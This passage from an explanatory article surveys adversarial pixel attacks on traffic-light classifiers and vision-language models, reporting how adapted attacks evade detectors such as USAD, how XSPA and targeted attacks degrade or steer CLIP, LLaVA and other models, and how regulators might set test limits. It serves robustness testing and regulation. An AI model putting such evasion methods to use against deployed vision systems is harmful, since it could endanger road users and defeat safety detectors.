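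The researchers then adapted the attack by repairing each intermediate picture during the search and checking whether it still fooled the network, with up to ten attempts per picture. The attack evaded the detector for only 7 of 100 pictures. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the search used the repair step only to check its results, not to choose its changes. It also still looked for scattered changes, although step 2 gives an attacker an obvious reason to try connected ones.

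False alarms would be a problem on the road. A version of the detector trained on both attacks had a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, which at 30 frames a second would mean a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds. If the car braked at each one, the detector would be more dangerous than the specks.

A newer method, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), compares a batch of incoming pictures with a collection of known clean ones. It tests whether the network's internal features are more or less spread out than usual, and whether those features react differently to a little random noise. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent per batch, it detected essentially every batch of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures altered by sparse projected gradient descent with budgets of 10 to 100 pixels.

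In those tests, all 50 pictures had been altered. In tests of attacks that change every pixel slightly, the researchers mixed ordinary pictures into the batch, and detection fell to 90 per cent with 20 altered pictures and 35 per cent with 10. A single altered picture of a red light among 49 ordinary frames would probably go unnoticed. The method suits an online service that receives a stream of pictures from an attacker better than it suits a car at a junction. It can also flag a harmless shift in the pictures as an attack.

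Zhou, Tian and colleagues also tried adapted attacks, again changing every pixel slightly. Detection fell from 100 to 82 per cent with batches of 10 pictures but stayed near 100 per cent with batches of 20 or more. It is still unclear whether an adapted few-pixel attack would evade detection more often.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which describe pictures in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. A tester therefore has to define a set of possible answers before measuring a targeted distance. For example, the tester could ask "Is the light red or green?" and count the pixels that must change to turn the answer from "red" to "green".

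In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed only the pixels in a thin X across the picture. In a 384 by 384 picture, that was 1,532 pixels, or 1.04 per cent. They started with CLIP-style models, which compare a picture with short texts and choose the best match. On 300 photographs with 80 possible labels, accuracy fell as follows.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
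| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 61% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 64% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 41% |

The changes also carried over to models that write captions and answer questions. A score for how well captions matched the pictures fell from 78.6 to 46.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 70.2 to 11.6 for OpenFlamingo. GPT-4 did the scoring, so the exact figures depend on how it rated the captions.

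The X was fixed before the search began, so the result is not a minimum. A search that could choose which pixels to change might need far fewer. The models are also open ones from around 2023, so results on them are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack caused an error for 95 per cent of ImageNet pictures on average, compared with 51 per cent of the 300 photographs. ImageNet's longer list of labels may be one reason, but the pictures also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

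Attacks that may alter every pixel don't measure how many pixels must change, but they show the same gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered 1,000 pictures to attack four small open models. They tried either to spoil the model's description or to make it describe another picture, chosen at random. Each colour value could change by 5 to 20 per cent of its range.

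| Model | Wrong description | Description of the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94–98% | 9–25% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | over 99% | 41–47% |
| FastVLM-7B | over 99% | 26–30% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93–97% | about 2% |

The four models look almost equally fragile in the first column but differ clearly in the second, which shows that Phi-3.5-Vision is very hard to steer, at least with this method.

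### Setting a limit for each harmful error

A tester can use targeted distances by listing the errors that matter and setting a limit for each. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| The light is | The network outputs | Likely result | Pixels a search may change | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | "green" | the car enters the junction on red | 5 | 0.1% |
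| red | "no light" | the car may not stop, unless a map reveals the missing light | 5 | 0.5% |
| green | "red" | the car stops without need | 5 | 5% |

The pixel limit should be based on the physical situation. If one input pixel covers 5 by 5 centimetres at the lamp, a limit of four pixels allows a mark of 10 by 10 centimetres. Distant lights would need a smaller limit, because changing a few pixels could make the lamp look green to a human viewer too.

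The test also needs enough pictures. If a search fails on all of n randomly chosen pictures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the search's success rate on similar pictures is below about 3 ÷ n. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent, the search must fail on every one of about 3,000 correctly classified pictures of red lights. Wicker and colleagues' targeted set had only 500 pictures, and not all of them showed red lights. Their network would fail the first row anyway. They show a red light that the network classified as green after a one-pixel change, and if it came from the 500, that one picture is 0.2 per cent of the set, twice the limit.

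A search can show that a network breaks the limit, but not that it stays within it. A regulator could therefore use searches to reject networks, and ask for certificates where the stakes are high enough to justify them. To guard against gradient masking, the regulator should include searches that the manufacturer has not trained the network to resist.

Even a complete table would leave out ordinary errors, such as misreading an unaltered red light in the rain.

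### What law and standards ask for

None of the main public documents sets a limit of this kind. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, explicitly including adversarial examples. The Act doesn't specify how many changed pixels a system must withstand or which errors to test.

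Unlike most other products, cars remain largely under existing vehicle-approval law. The Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when writing new vehicle rules. Article 15 would therefore apply only indirectly to a traffic-light classifier in a car.

The 2025 terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. It gives testers and manufacturers common terms for attacks and defences, including targeted and untargeted attacks, but sets no pass mark.

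ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, comes closest to a test procedure. Its first part (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network. The user still has to choose the range of inputs to cover and the property to prove, for example that no change of up to five pixels turns red into green.

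Morshed and colleagues propose going further, with mandatory robustness testing, disclosure of incidents and safety thresholds for each field of use. The published averages are a poor basis for setting thresholds for traffic lights, because they mix different original classes and their unit of distance is unclear.
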